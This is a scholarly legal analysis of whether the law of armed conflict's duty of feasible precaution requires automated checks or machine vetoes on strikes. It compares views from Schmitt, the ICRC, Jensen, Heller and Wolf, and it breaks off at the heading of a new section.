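Accuracy doesn't help if the attacker has chosen the wrong building. In Afghanistan, American aircraft twice bombed ICRC warehouses by mistake. Markham and Schmitt (2013), in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict*, note that the weapons landed exactly where the crews had aimed them, and that the targeting process had failed. This counts in favour of automated checks, because most of those proposed look for errors of identification, while better guidance reduces only errors of aim.

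### The duty that survived

The lawyers Schmitt and Widmar call categorical statements that attackers must use precision weapons "simply incorrect", but they accept that an attacker must choose a less harmful weapon or tactic if it is feasible and sacrifices no military advantage. In their example of an insurgent leader in a building, the attacker need not use a less powerful bomb to spare civilians if that would significantly lower the chance of success. By the same rule, the attacker must use the smaller bomb if it is available and would work just as well.

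For sensors, the conditional duty can be strict. Markham and Schmitt argue that an attack is unlawful if it is made without a precision capability that a reasonable person fighting in the same circumstances would consider feasible to use and helpful in identifying the target. Schmitt adds that price does not justify leaving equipment unused once a force has it in the field. So even prominent opponents of a standing duty would find a commander in breach for leaving a helpful check switched off when running it had no drawbacks. They differ from Grimal and Pollard mainly over how often such cases will arise.

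Lawyers can read the condition about military advantage in two ways. Taken literally, Schmitt and Widmar's wording would excuse an attacker from any precaution that reduced military advantage even slightly, and the humanitarian considerations in the definition of "feasible" would have almost no effect. In an earlier article, Schmitt calls instead for a balance. The more civilian harm an attacker expects, the more risk it is reasonable to ask the attacking forces to accept. Markham and Schmitt likewise cite an expert manual on air and missile warfare for the view that attackers must accept some risks for humanitarian reasons. If the law requires this balancing, a check that delayed a strike by a minute could be compulsory when it was likely to save lives, whereas the literal reading would let the attacker omit it if the delay reduced military advantage at all.

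Under the literal reading, the law never requires a precaution that sacrifices military advantage. So it could require some alerts but almost never a final veto, because every false block sacrifices some advantage unless a person can override it quickly. Anyone who argues for a binding veto must therefore rely on the rule that balances civilian harm against lost military advantage.

Much of this literature comes from a small circle. Schmitt wrote or co-wrote three of these works, as well as the study of autonomous weapons with Thurnher, and Lucas was a serving American officer. But the position does have wider support. The manual on air and missile warfare supports the view that states do not have to acquire precision weapons. Schmitt helped to draft it, but Yoram Dinstein led the work with a group of international experts. Gross (2016), who favours a duty to use drones, reports in *The New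 Way of War* that most writers on precision munitions found no corresponding duty in existing law.

### Drones and unequal burdens

Gross extends the debate to drones, which are a closer match for automated checks because they observe as well as strike. No treaty or customary rule requires a force to use them. States have little consistent practice, and Gross finds no sign that they feel legally bound. But Gross thinks lawyers can derive a duty from existing legal principles. If a drone can attack more accurately and with less danger to civilians than the alternatives, a commander who must take all feasible precautions has a strong legal reason to choose it. Gross would work out the duty's limits case by case as experience accumulates, and does not expect states to write them into a treaty.

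In a companion post on Just Security, Gross applies the reasoning to any "more accurate weapon", which makes the duty harder to define. A force might have to use up all its accurate weapons before it could use any others, and lawyers would have to decide what makes one weapon more accurate than another. Defining accuracy is the more serious problem for automated checks, because one program may overlook fewer hospitals while another wrongly stops fewer lawful strikes. There may therefore be no single "more accurate" check for a commander to choose.

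A duty to use advanced equipment would also weigh more on rich states. Gross reports that between 75 and 87 countries had drones at the time, and that 26 of them had models that were or had been armed. If the law required every state to use drones, a state without them would have to break the law or stop fighting, even in self-defence. If it required only states that own drones to use them, the two sides in a war would have different obligations, although the laws of war traditionally apply equally to aggressor and victim. The legal scholar Gabriella Blum, whose work Gross discusses, points out that trade and environmental law often impose heavier obligations on richer states, but she thinks it politically unlikely that states would write such differences into the laws of war.

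This objection is weaker than it looks, because Article 57 already holds both sides to one rule that requires more of the better-equipped side. What is feasible depends partly on what an attacker has. Schmitt accepts that belligerents bear different legal burdens according to the precision equipment they possess, and cites the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which observes that one side may own a modern reconnaissance device that the other lacks. India, which wanted to protect poorer states, stated its understanding that the article does not require a party to act beyond its means. But Lucas observes that the same reasoning can imply that a state with a more precise weapon must use it when it would spare civilians and still accomplish the mission.

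The burden on richer states is a stronger objection to telling them what to buy. Markham and Schmitt describe the battlefield as "come as you are", meaning that the law governs how a force fights with the equipment it has and does not oblige it to acquire more. Schmitt takes this view even where affordable technology would save many civilians, and allows only that there may be a moral duty to buy it.

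If the duty covers only safeguards a state already has, a state can avoid it by never acquiring them, and Gross worries that a strict duty would encourage this. Extending the duty to development and purchase would remove the incentive. But lawyers would then have to decide how much a government must spend, and whether it may decline because it objects to the technology or expects no wars. Gross regards the extension as logical but does not settle its limits. Requiring states to develop or buy safeguards would also differ from most rules on weapons, which restrict what states may use.

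### Where software differs from bombs

The sensors and people that software relies on can be scarce, even though software itself does not run out as bombs do. Schmitt would also consider how long an attacker would need to gather and process more information, and how much doing so would reduce the uncertainty.

These factors matter little for a program that only compares coordinates with a list of hospitals, but a program that looks for children in live video needs a drone overhead, an unjammed data link, and someone who can act on the result. Schmitt and Widmar would allow an attacker whose drones are needed elsewhere to rely instead on a soldier with binoculars or night-vision goggles.

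Gross cites an estimate that the US military needs about 30 people to operate a Predator or Reaper drone and another 80 to analyse the information it collects, a staffing burden that limited American drone operations over Syria. Software that did some of the analysts' work would ease this burden, but a check that produced many alerts for them to investigate would add to it.

Software also makes it harder to distinguish acquiring a safeguard from using one. An air force that never bought guided bombs does not have them. But suppose a force has installed an emblem detector in one type of missile and could load the same program into another type overnight. If it doesn't, it might be failing to use something it has or declining to acquire something new, and the "come as you are" principle does not make clear which. The easier the program is to install, the more its absence looks like a choice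 about how to attack. It looks more like a procurement decision if the second missile has a different camera and the combination needs months of testing.

A flaw in a widely copied program can affect every strike that relies on it, whereas a failed guidance kit sends one bomb astray. A force may therefore have good reason to use different checks in different units, or to keep a human check that works differently. A legal duty to use one particular program would take away that choice.

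Enemies also adapt to new technology. Before the 2003 invasion, Iraq acquired equipment to jam the satellite signals that guide bombs. An American general said the jamming had no effect and US forces had destroyed all six jammers, one with a satellite-guided weapon. Lucas is more concerned about human shields, arguing that as attackers become more precise, ruthless leaders have more reason to put military equipment among civilians.

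A machine veto could strengthen the incentive to use civilians as shields. If an enemy learned that a missile would turn away whenever it detected thirty civilians, it could protect any target by keeping thirty people beside it. A human commander would also have to count civilians forced to act as shields when weighing proportionality. But the commander could still attack if the target was important enough, so the enemy could not be sure the shields would work. A machine veto would remove that uncertainty unless the commander could override it.

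Sceptics of a standing duty can still see a use for programmed limits. Markham and Schmitt suggest that future autonomous weapons could estimate civilian harm using a method similar to the one military staffs already use. That estimate could be the basis for "proportionality red lines", pre-programmed limits that would preclude an attack on a given type of target. Such limits are very close to a machine veto, but Markham and Schmitt offer them as a way an autonomous weapon might comply with the law, and do not suggest that weapons under human control must have them.

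### Policy and legal obligation

Armed forces sometimes adopt strict safeguards without believing that the law requires them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American planners used computer models to estimate civilian casualties. When an estimate exceeded 30, the mission needed the approval of the Secretary of Defense. American forces struck twenty such targets. The procedure resembled a machine veto that the Secretary could override, since a high estimate held up a strike until he approved it. But Schmitt says explicitly that no law required approval at a higher level. In Schmitt's account, the United States recognised that others would judge it harshly for harming civilians when it had such precise weapons.

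State practice can become customary law only if states follow it out of a sense of legal obligation (*opinio juris*) rather than as policy. Lucas found too little practice and too little legal belief to support a customary rule on precision munitions. The United States used them heavily, but many other states still relied on unguided bombs. Armed forces valued guided weapons mainly for their efficiency. Lucas quotes an American general who said that two modern aircraft with four bombs could do what two raids of 300 bombers had failed to do in the Second World War. Political leaders wanted to limit civilian deaths partly to keep public support. Lucas also expected weapons to change faster than custom could form, and thought that international law generally relies on broad principles rather than rules about particular devices.

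Matthew Waxman, a scholar associated with the RAND research organisation, argued that by consistently using precision weapons in cities, the United States encouraged the expectation that it would always do so, and might help to create a legal rule that it opposed. A state can exempt itself from a new customary rule by objecting persistently while the rule is forming, but American conduct seemed to contradict any such objection. Similarly, if the forces that have automated checks used them on every strike for decades, they would find it harder to maintain that they were free to stop.

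American statements on military AI have so far presented such safeguards as beneficial rather than legally required. In 2018 the United States submitted *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems* to talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. The paper lists ways autonomy could protect civilians. For example, munitions could destroy or deactivate themselves, and software could make commanders more aware of nearby civilians or improve estimates of an attack's effects. The United States used these benefits to argue against stigmatising or banning the technology, but did not argue that states must adopt it.

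The Defense Department's Law of War Manual takes a similar position. It says autonomy can improve the way forces apply the law, and gives the example of munitions that deactivate themselves. It also says the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons, not on weapons. A person could still have a duty to use an automated check, but the manual does not support the idea that the check itself has legal duties.

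The 2023 version of the department's directive on autonomy in weapons comes closer to requiring a machine veto. An autonomous weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or obtain further input from an operator. The trigger for this compulsory automatic stop is a departure from human instructions, not the discovery of a civilian. The directive is also an internal order that the department can change.

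In the same year the United States issued a political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It says states should consider how to use AI to better protect civilians, and should have safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is expressly non-binding, and a state that believed it already had a legal duty to use AI to protect civilians would hardly say that it "should consider" doing so.

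The department's 2022 action plan on civilian harm goes further and says that its measures should not be taken to imply a legal requirement. In December 2022 Congress wrote part of this work into law by creating a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, but the statute does not prescribe equipment for a strike. In 2025 the Pentagon moved to close the offices that carried out the plan. Lawyers who want a legal duty can cite this as a reason not to leave civilian protection to policy, but it is also evidence that the United States did not regard the plan as binding.

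Israel's best-known statement on AI in targeting came in 2024, after press reports about the use of AI to select targets in Gaza. The Israeli military said its information systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine proposed targets independently and verify that they were lawful. The statement concerns human review and does not express a belief that a machine must in turn check the humans.

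### Treaty negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocol on mines and booby-traps supplies the usual definition of "feasible". In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that states should consider using emerging technologies to help uphold international humanitarian law. In 2023 their group of experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Software could enforce these limits, but a commander could also meet them by choosing where and when to use the weapon. Neither text requires a program that checks strikes for signs of unlawful harm, or requires that such a program be able to stop a strike.

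The parties then asked the group to draft elements of a possible instrument and to report to a review conference scheduled for November 2026. They work by consensus, so a single state can keep a requirement out of the text. The group's mandate also covers only autonomous weapons, not software that advises a human on targets or an ordinary missile that a human aims. Even a strict instrument would therefore leave a strike like the one on the school in Minab to the general duty of precaution.

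## The case that precautions must rest on human judgment

The military lawyers who oppose a standing duty defend the commander's judgment as a freedom to choose among safeguards, while humanitarian organisations defend it as a responsibility that commanders cannot give away. These organisations read Article 57 as addressing human beings, whose judgment a machine may inform but not replace. This view grew out of the campaign against autonomous weapons, so its supporters have written mostly about machines that start attacks and hardly at all about machines that can only stop them.

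### Why the law might need a person

The textual argument begins with the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper published in October 2025 and since revised, points out that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so only people can apply the law on their behalf. Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must therefore determine whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgment. Machines can do technical tasks, but a person has to judge whether the target is a military objective and whether the machine's work is good enough to rely on. For example, a commander who uses a hospital detector would need to know the conditions in which it fails.

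The ICRC also argues that legal categories depend on context that sensors miss. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected from attack, but one who steals them to help the enemy loses that protection while doing so. Canada and the United States take a white flag to mean a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium take it to mean surrender. The ICRC concludes that nobody can reduce such assessments to numbers in a target profile, the generalised description that triggers an autonomous weapon.

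This argument is stronger against machines that attack than against machines that hold back. A program that cannot tell the two thieves apart should not choose which of them to kill, but a program can hold fire at every white flag without interpreting what the flag means.

The ICRC holds that technical features such as a self-deactivation mechanism do not by themselves satisfy the duty of precaution. Instructions given in advance are not enough either, because the duty to cancel an attack continues while it is under way. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon must first assess every strike it might make. By the same reasoning, a commander could not launch a doubtful strike and rely on the software to catch the mistake.

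According to the ICRC, Article 57 may sometimes require an attacker to choose an autonomous weapon that a person can quickly deactivate over one that nobody can, or to use a non-autonomous weapon instead. On this reading, the duty of feasible precaution may already require equipment with a particular safeguard. But that safeguard is a person's power to stop a machine, whereas a machine veto would let a machine block a person's decision.

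The ICRC holds that autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise must be able to destroy or neutralise themselves, with self-deactivation as a backup. Similarly, a 1907 Hague convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once their user had lost control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some munitions from its ban only if, among other conditions, their submunitions can destroy and deactivate themselves. These stops are final, and no commander reviews them at the time. They respond to lost control or the passage of time rather than to the sight of a civilian, and states agreed on them in special treaties. Still, they show that the human-judgment view is compatible in principle with a machine that ends its own use of force.

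The ICRC's paper does not cover AI decision-support systems, or missiles that home in on a target a person has chosen. The organisation did address decision support in an earlier paper from 2019, which Jensen quotes. It said that the design and use of AI systems in attacks must enable combatants to make the legal judgments themselves. A final veto fits that test poorly, but a veto that an officer can override fits it if the officer has time to think.

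Richard Moyes and Albane Guyot of the campaign group Article 36 go further. Their statement *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, which looks ahead to the 2026 review conference on conventional weapons, calls on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until new international rules are in place. They want to protect international law as a framework built around human decisions. They reply to states that expect AI to protect civilians that the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation, and that imagined benefits should not outweigh the harm civilians have actually suffered. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) likewise warns that new military technologies, including AI, often increase risks instead of making battlefields safer for civilians.

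A check that recommends no targets falls outside the halt that Article 36 demands, but the factual objection may still apply to it. If a force cited its checks as a reason to approve AI-generated targets faster, even a working check could contribute to the pattern Moyes and Guyot describe. But this is a warning about practice and doesn't settle what Article 57 means.

### The freedom not to fire

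Many objections to autonomous weapons would weaken if the weapons became very accurate. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) raise one that is meant to hold even then. They assume that such weapons might follow the law at least as well as people do, but worry that the machines would always use all the force the law allows against every lawful target.

Shany and Shereshevsky argue from the premise that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but never oblige anyone to make them. They cite George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which he declines to shoot an enemy soldier running half dressed along a parapet, holding up his trousers, though he could lawfully have fired. Orwell's choice matters more to them than his pity. A person with a weapon can decline to use it for any reason or none, and the person targeted can hope for that. The two connect this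 possibility of restraint to human dignity, which in their view includes the belief that one's life is not fixed in advance.

They claim less legal force for the argument. They find no explicit rule in IHL that requires human control over each use of force. The principle of humanity gives them some support, and human rights law gives them more, because the UN Human Rights Committee reads the right to life as including life with dignity. They would prefer states to write a specific rule. They also accept that a dramatic reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection, and that the objection would weaken if engineers built machines that sometimes held back as people do.

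Shany and Shereshevsky do not discuss machine vetoes, and most of their argument does not count against one. If software could lock Orwell's rifle, he could still choose to spare the man on the parapet, and the man would have a second chance of survival if Orwell chose to shoot. It also helps the veto's supporters that IHL never obliges anyone to attack, so a commander whom a machine stops has not broken the law. At times Shany and Shereshevsky write as if any choice were valuable, which would be a reason against a final veto, but the soldiers in their examples all decline to fire.

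A veto would not replace the restraint they value, though. The man with the trousers was a lawful target, so a program that checked only for unlawful harm would have allowed the shot. A soldier might also come to rely on the check, and fire where he would once have hesitated, because the software had not blocked the shot. Someone like the man with the trousers could then be killed, but Shany and Shereshevsky would probably not count this as a loss of agency. In their discussion of decision-support systems, they hold that a formal ability to reject the machine's recommendation is enough, even if people under pressure tend to defer to it.

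### Whether the law cares who does the analysis

If Article 57 prescribes an analysis, as Jensen argues, then it matters only that someone or something carries it out properly. Jensen would hold weapons to the "best application possible" of the law, rather than the best that is humanly possible. Paul Ney, then General Counsel of the US Defense Department, made the same argument in a 2019 speech, saying that the treaties aim to protect civilians and that human control can serve that purpose but should not be an end in itself.

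Jensen reads "those who plan or decide" as assigning responsibility at every level of command. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and several other states worried that the phrase would burden junior officers. A large majority still wanted a single provision for all situations, including close combat, where a low-ranking officer may have to decide. Jensen concludes that the phrase also covers commanders who send an autonomous weapon into battle and the people who develop and review it, so that someone is always responsible for the attack.

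Jensen borrows an example of a routine attack from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot flies to a target that a planning cell, which includes a lawyer, has already reviewed. Bad weather hides the ground. The pilot relies on the briefing, on the aircraft's computer to suggest when to release the weapon, and on the guidance system to steer it. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law.

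The example shows that the person who releases a weapon need not make the legal judgment. The planning cell still made it, so the example leaves open whether some person must. The ICRC could accept all of this. The two sides actually disagree about how far ahead of an attack, and in how general a form, a person may make the judgment.

Jensen's reading of Article 57(2)(b), the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, matters most for vetoes. Jensen accepts that nobody can recall some attacks once they have begun, such as a shell from a field gun. But Jensen argues that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence for doing so comes from outside or from the weapon itself. This amounts to a legal duty to build in a machine veto. The duty applies only to weapons that select their own targets, not to a missile that a human has aimed. It also creates less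 conflict with commanders, since the software is mainly correcting its own choice of target.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller argues that critics often compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, though decades of psychological research suggest that no such soldier exists. In a footnote, Heller concludes that if a state could minimise civilian casualties by using an autonomous weapon instead of soldiers, the duty of constant care in Article 57(1) would require it to do so. The footnote does not address cost or scarcity, which dominated the debate over precision weapons.

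Heller favours certification before an attack, an idea from M.L. Cummings, over human control during it. People would confirm before the fighting, when they have time to think, that the target is lawful and that the weapon can do the job at least as well as soldiers. In Heller's account, operators who supervise a machine in combat tend either to accept its decisions uncritically or to distrust it and override it when it is right. Telling them to double-check does not fix uncritical acceptance and can lead them to distrust the machine and override correct decisions.

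That counts against both alerts and overrides, and Heller comes close to endorsing a final veto. Citing roboticists, Heller suggests that engineers could program basic rules of IHL into a weapon so that no operator or commander could override them. The weapon would be unable to attack anything it had classified as civilian, whatever its orders. Heller calls this the machine equivalent of disobeying an unlawful order. The comparison holds only when the classification is correct. Heller concedes that machines will sometimes struggle to distinguish civilians from fighters, and a weapon that mistook a fighter for a civilian would disobey a lawful order to attack.

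Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, considers weapons that continue to learn while in use. Hua finds it far from clear that the duty of constant care requires any minimum level of human control over them. Hua would reconsider any blanket rule that a person must approve each attack in advance or be able to override the system at any time, because such control might make these weapons comply less well with the law. Hua's alternative builds on legal scholar Alan Schuller's test of whether the weapon's compliance with the law is reasonably predictable. Hua would also have designers program the weapon to minimise civilian harm as far as possible.

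A rule that every machine veto must allow an override would be a similar blanket rule. But Hua also describes learning systems as hard to predict and hard to explain afterwards, which is a good reason to want an override. If a program blocks a strike without an explanation, an officer cannot weigh the grounds for the block against what they know. The ICRC regards a weapon as indiscriminate when its opacity keeps the user from directing it at a specific target. A check that only blocks strikes cannot be indiscriminate in that sense, since it attacks nothing, but it could still block lawful strikes in patterns that nobody foresaw.

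### Whether stopping force differs from starting it

Under a final veto, a strike can go ahead only if a commander judges it lawful and the machine raises no objection. Human judgment is still necessary for every attack, but it is no longer sufficient. Most of the case for human judgment supports only the claim that it is necessary. The ICRC wants people to determine whether attacks are lawful, and a machine's decision to block an attack cannot lead to an unlawful one. A 2016 briefing by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, which Jensen quotes, likewise starts from the premise that a machine should not apply force without human control. The usual objection to delegated killing therefore seems not to apply to a veto.

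But a machine that can only stop force can still determine who dies. Suppose a machine gun in a house has pinned down a patrol, which calls for a strike. Software detects a small figure in the next room, classifies it as a child, and blocks the strike. The patrol leader has watched the family leave and can see that the figure is a crouching gunner. Two soldiers die before anyone finds another way to silence the gun. By blocking the strike, the software took away the soldiers' means of defending themselves. So although it killed nobody, and many people think killing is worse than letting die, it did more than let them die. Article 57 covers such strikes because the Protocol's definition of an attack includes violence in defence.

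Heller makes a related point about mercy. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers spared a German who was enjoying the spring day in full view. Their sergeant objected that the man's friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were. Heller adds that if enough soldiers held back like this, their side would lose, even if it was defending itself against aggression.

Blocked strikes could also harm civilians indirectly. If vetoes are built into only the most accurate weapons, a commander whose guided missile is blocked may turn to artillery, which has no veto and spreads its damage more widely.

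A veto that turns a missile away from a hospital in mid-flight does more than stop an attack, because the missile still has to come down somewhere. Unless people have chosen the place beforehand, the software chooses it, and the objections to machines that select targets apply on a small scale. The difference between stopping an attack and starting one is therefore clearest before launch. This is awkward for the veto's supporters, because the practical case for an automatic stop is strongest in a missile's last seconds.

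A final machine veto on proportionality would also let software overrule the commander's legal judgment. The ICRC explains that military advantage is hard to specify in advance because destroying two identical objects can bring very different advantages as the wider military situation changes. Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, assess the advantage of an attack as a whole rather than of its isolated parts. A strike on one radar may achieve little alone but much as part of an attack on an air-defence system. Software that assessed one strike at a time could undervalue that strike and block it.

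This objection has less force against a check for protected emblems, because that check is mostly factual. People can also exercise judgment in advance by setting the limit that the machine enforces. The ICRC distrusts advance judgments because circumstances may change before the strike and make the strike unlawful. If the limit only stops attacks, a change of circumstances can make a stop unnecessary but cannot make it a breach of Article 57.

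A state could therefore adopt a final machine veto as policy without contradicting the human-judgment view. It is much harder to see how Article 57 could require one on that view. If a commander has properly judged an attack to be lawful, a rule that made the commander follow a machine's contrary finding would give the machine the legal authority that this view reserves for people.

### Which designs each view can accept

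None of these writers takes a position on the whole scale from alert to final veto. The positions in the table are inferences from what they say about similar systems.

| View | Advisory alert | Veto with override | Final veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Yes, but not as the only precaution | Yes, if a person has time and information to decide | As a limit set by people, but not to replace their judgment of proportionality |
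| Article 36 | Doubtful if it speeds up approval of AI-recommended targets | Doubtful for the same reason | More doubtful, because no person makes the last decision |
| Shany and Shereshevsky | Yes | Yes | Largely, since people can still hold fire |
| Jensen | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it applies the law at least as well as people do |
| Heller | Yes, but operators may ignore it | Yes, but operators may override it wrongly | Yes, for targets correctly classified as civilian |
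| Hua | Yes | Yes, but not as a universal requirement | Yes, if its compliance with the law is predictable |

A machine veto that a human can override attracts the least opposition, but the override is of little use in a missile's last seconds. If a red cross comes into view only then, the commander approved the strike without knowing about the emblem, so letting the missile continue would not respect any human judgment about a marked building. In that case, even the view that precautions must rest on human judgment supports the machine's veto more than the strike.

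## When an automated check counts as feasible

Because Article 57 requires only feasible precautions, a lawyer who accepts a machine veto in principle must still weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) offers a method for doing this. The paper is about AI systems that propose targets, but its method also works for software that vetoes them.

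### Where mistakes enter

Wolf divides the choice of a target into stages, and a mistake at any stage can lead to an attack on civilians. In legal qualification, people decide whom or what the law lets them attack, which may be a single bridge or a whole class, such as the active members of an armed group. In classification, they decide whether a particular person or object belongs to that class. They must first choose a method, such as soldiers' eyesight or software that sorts data for an analyst, and the features that count as signs of membership, such as a uniform. If they have classified someone from data alone, they must then identify and locate that person, which means making sure that the man at a certain address is the one they classified.

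Wolf illustrates the stages with Lavender, an Israeli system that *+972 Magazine* described in 2024. The accuracy of the magazine's account is disputed, and Wolf uses it only as an example. According to the magazine, Lavender scored most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, using signs such as frequently changing phones. Anyone above a set score became a proposed target, and an operator checked only that the person was male. A second program, "Where's Daddy?", then alerted operators when the target reached home. A civilian could die because the signs also fitted innocent people, because the software malfunctioned, or because the second program mistook someone else for the target.

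Legal commentaries usually illustrate the duty to verify with questions of qualification, such as whether a bridge is a military objective. Wolf argues that the duty must cover every stage. Suppose staff carefully establish that a factory is a lawful target, then order the attack from too high for the crew to distinguish it from similar civilian factories. If the duty ended with qualification, the staff would have met it even if the crew bombed a civilian factory by mistake. NATO bombed the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because it mistook the building for another, and lawyers commonly treat that as a failure of verification too.

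A check at one stage may not catch errors made at another. Software that compares a building with the photograph in the target file will confirm the match even if the file describes a clinic as a barracks. A lawyer who argues that a force had to use a check must therefore show both that the force had it and that it addresses the kind of mistake the force was likely to make. Mistakes in legal qualification are the hardest for software to catch, and Wolf finds little sign that states intend to use AI at that stage.

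### Benefit and cost

Wolf treats a precaution as feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military burden. The benefit is mainly the number of civilians it would save from death or injury. The burden includes delay, staff time, danger to the attacker's own forces, and lawful targets that get away. A state may argue that a particular precaution is too burdensome, though IHL does not normally allow this kind of argument. A state could not make it about the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects, for example. An attack without the precaution must still satisfy the rules on distinction and proportionality.

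The same improvement can be compulsory in one system and optional in another. Wolf compares a system in which two of every ten proposed targets are civilian with one in which one of every 100 is. If a slower calculation halved both error rates, it would remove one wrong target from every ten proposals in the worse system, but only one from every 200 in the better system. The delay might therefore be worthwhile only in the worse system. Oddly, this means that a force that already verifies its targets well has a weaker duty to add an automated check than a careless force does.

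In a footnote, Wolf separates this test from proportionality, which also weighs civilian harm against a military interest. Under Wolf's test, the drawbacks and benefits of a precaution need not be proportionate to each other. The decision-maker must consider both and determine which prevails. There is good reason to keep the two rules apart, because if feasibility used the proportionality standard, an attacker could skip any precaution so long as the resulting deaths were not excessive, and the separate duty would add very little. For example, an attack on a headquarters that would probably kill two passers-by might be proportionate, but it would still breach Article 57 if the attacker could, with no drawback, have waited ten minutes for them to walk away.

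Critics could object that Wolf's test lists the factors to weigh without assigning them weights. As with proportionality, the factors have no common unit, and whoever weighs them belongs to the side that bears the burden of the precaution. Courts may not correct a biased answer. Under a 2010 German decision, which Blank quotes in *The Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), a commander under pressure would breach proportionality only in cases of "obvious excess". If judges were equally lenient about feasibility, few omitted precautions would be unlawful. A military lawyer might instead object that the test is too demanding, because it requires estimates that commanders cannot make in the middle of a battle.

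Both complaints are fair, but they matter less when one safeguard prevents as many mistakes as another and causes less delay. Choosing between them then doesn't require deciding how much delay is acceptable to save a life.

### A hold for review compared with a final veto

In a hypothetical example, a force plans 1,000 strikes, 10 of which would hit civilians or civilian objects by mistake. An automated check stops 8 of these and misses 2. It also wrongly blocks 20 of the 990 lawful strikes.

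Under a hold for review, which is a machine veto with an override, people re-examine all 28 blocked strikes. We assume for now that they judge every one correctly. They cancel the 8 mistaken strikes and release the 20 lawful ones, but a quarter of the lawful targets escape during the review, so the force loses 5 lawful strikes. Under a final veto it loses all 20. The final veto therefore loses 15 more lawful strikes than the hold without sparing any more civilians, and no plausible version of the feasibility test would require that.

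Reviewers make mistakes, which changes the comparison. The table varies one assumption at a time. In each column, the first number is the mistaken strikes prevented and the second is the lawful strikes lost.

| Assumption | Hold for review | Final veto |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect review; a quarter of lawful targets escape | 8 prevented, 5 lost | 8 prevented, 20 lost |
| No lawful target escapes | 8 prevented, 0 lost | 8 prevented, 20 lost |
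| Every lawful target escapes | 8 prevented, 20 lost | 8 prevented, 20 lost |
| Reviewers wrongly release 2 of the 8 mistaken strikes | 6 prevented, 5 lost | 8 prevented, 20 lost |
| Reviewers wrongly release 6 of the 8 | 2 prevented, 5 lost | 8 prevented, 20 lost |
| The check falsely blocks 200 lawful strikes | 8 prevented, 50 lost | 8 prevented, 200 lost |

If reviewers wrongly release 2 of the 8 mistaken strikes, a final veto prevents 2 more mistaken strikes than a hold does, but it also blocks 15 more lawful ones. If they wrongly release 6, the veto prevents 6 more mistaken strikes and still blocks 15 more lawful ones. A court therefore has more reason to demand a final veto when a force's officers release almost every held strike, although training those officers better or giving the job to someone else would usually be less burdensome.

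A count of strikes leaves out their military purpose. Suppose that each mistaken strike would kill five civilians on average. If reviewers wrongly release 2 of these strikes, a final veto saves ten more civilians than a hold does. But if the 15 lawful targets it gives up are rocket launchers that would each go on to kill one civilian, fifteen civilians die and the final veto fails on humanitarian grounds alone. If the targets are half-empty supply depots, saving the ten lives may well be worth more than destroying the depots.

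When every lawful target will escape before anyone can review the block, a hold loses as many lawful strikes as a final veto does. In that case, the final veto is the better safeguard if the reviewers make mistakes. One example is a missile that detects a red cross two seconds before impact.

Reviews also take staff time. At half an hour each, 28 reviews per 1,000 strikes take 14 hours, which most headquarters could spare. With 200 false blocks, 208 reviews take 104 hours, and staff may start to approve releases without looking at them. So the law can more easily require a hold for review than a final veto, but only if the check is accurate enough to keep the queue short. Whether a real check is that accurate must be shown separately.

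### What counts as available

A precaution is feasible only if the attacker has access to it, and states have described that access differently. Blank quotes the declarations Austria and Britain made when they ratified Additional Protocol I. Austria said that commanders base their decisions on the information "actually available" at the time, while Britain referred to information "reasonably available" to them.

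The difference between "actually available" and "reasonably available" information could matter for a check that nobody has run. Suppose staff could compare their target list with a public map in an afternoon, but never do. On a narrow reading, the map's contents were not actually available, because they never reached the commander. They were still reasonably available, since anyone with a web browser could have looked them up. The narrow reading is hard to defend here because the duty to verify is partly a duty to look for information, and a commander who could plead ignorance after failing to look would have no such duty. The disagreement is mainly about checks that take more effort or money to obtain.

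A system that a state would have to develop or buy is at the far end of the scale. Like the lawyers in the debate over precision weapons, Blank finds no duty to procure anything, and cites several military manuals. The German manual says that forces need not use precision-guided ammunition, but that in some situations they may be unable to distinguish targets or limit civilian harm without it. By the same reasoning, a force would not have to own an emblem detector, but if it had no other way to verify a certain kind of target, it might have to not attack such targets until it got one.

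With modest effort, a force could obtain many programs that it does not already run. An ally may have a better list of hospitals, or another unit may already use the program. The time available is probably the best guide to whether obtaining a check is feasible. A patrol under fire has only what it carries, but a headquarters that spends three months planning a campaign can ask an ally for a list, load it and test it before the first strike. If it does not ask, the planners are at fault, rather than the crew who later flew without the list.

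The text of Article 57 suggests a limit on what planners must obtain in advance. A sceptic could object that this reasoning leads step by step to a duty to procure, since a government can obtain almost anything if it starts early enough. But paragraph 2(a) applies to those who plan or decide on an attack, and a legislature voting on next year's budget does neither. On that reading, planners must obtain what is within their own power before the attack, but need not wait for equipment that only a new procurement programme could provide. The two declarations do not settle exactly where that limit lies.

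### Lack of time

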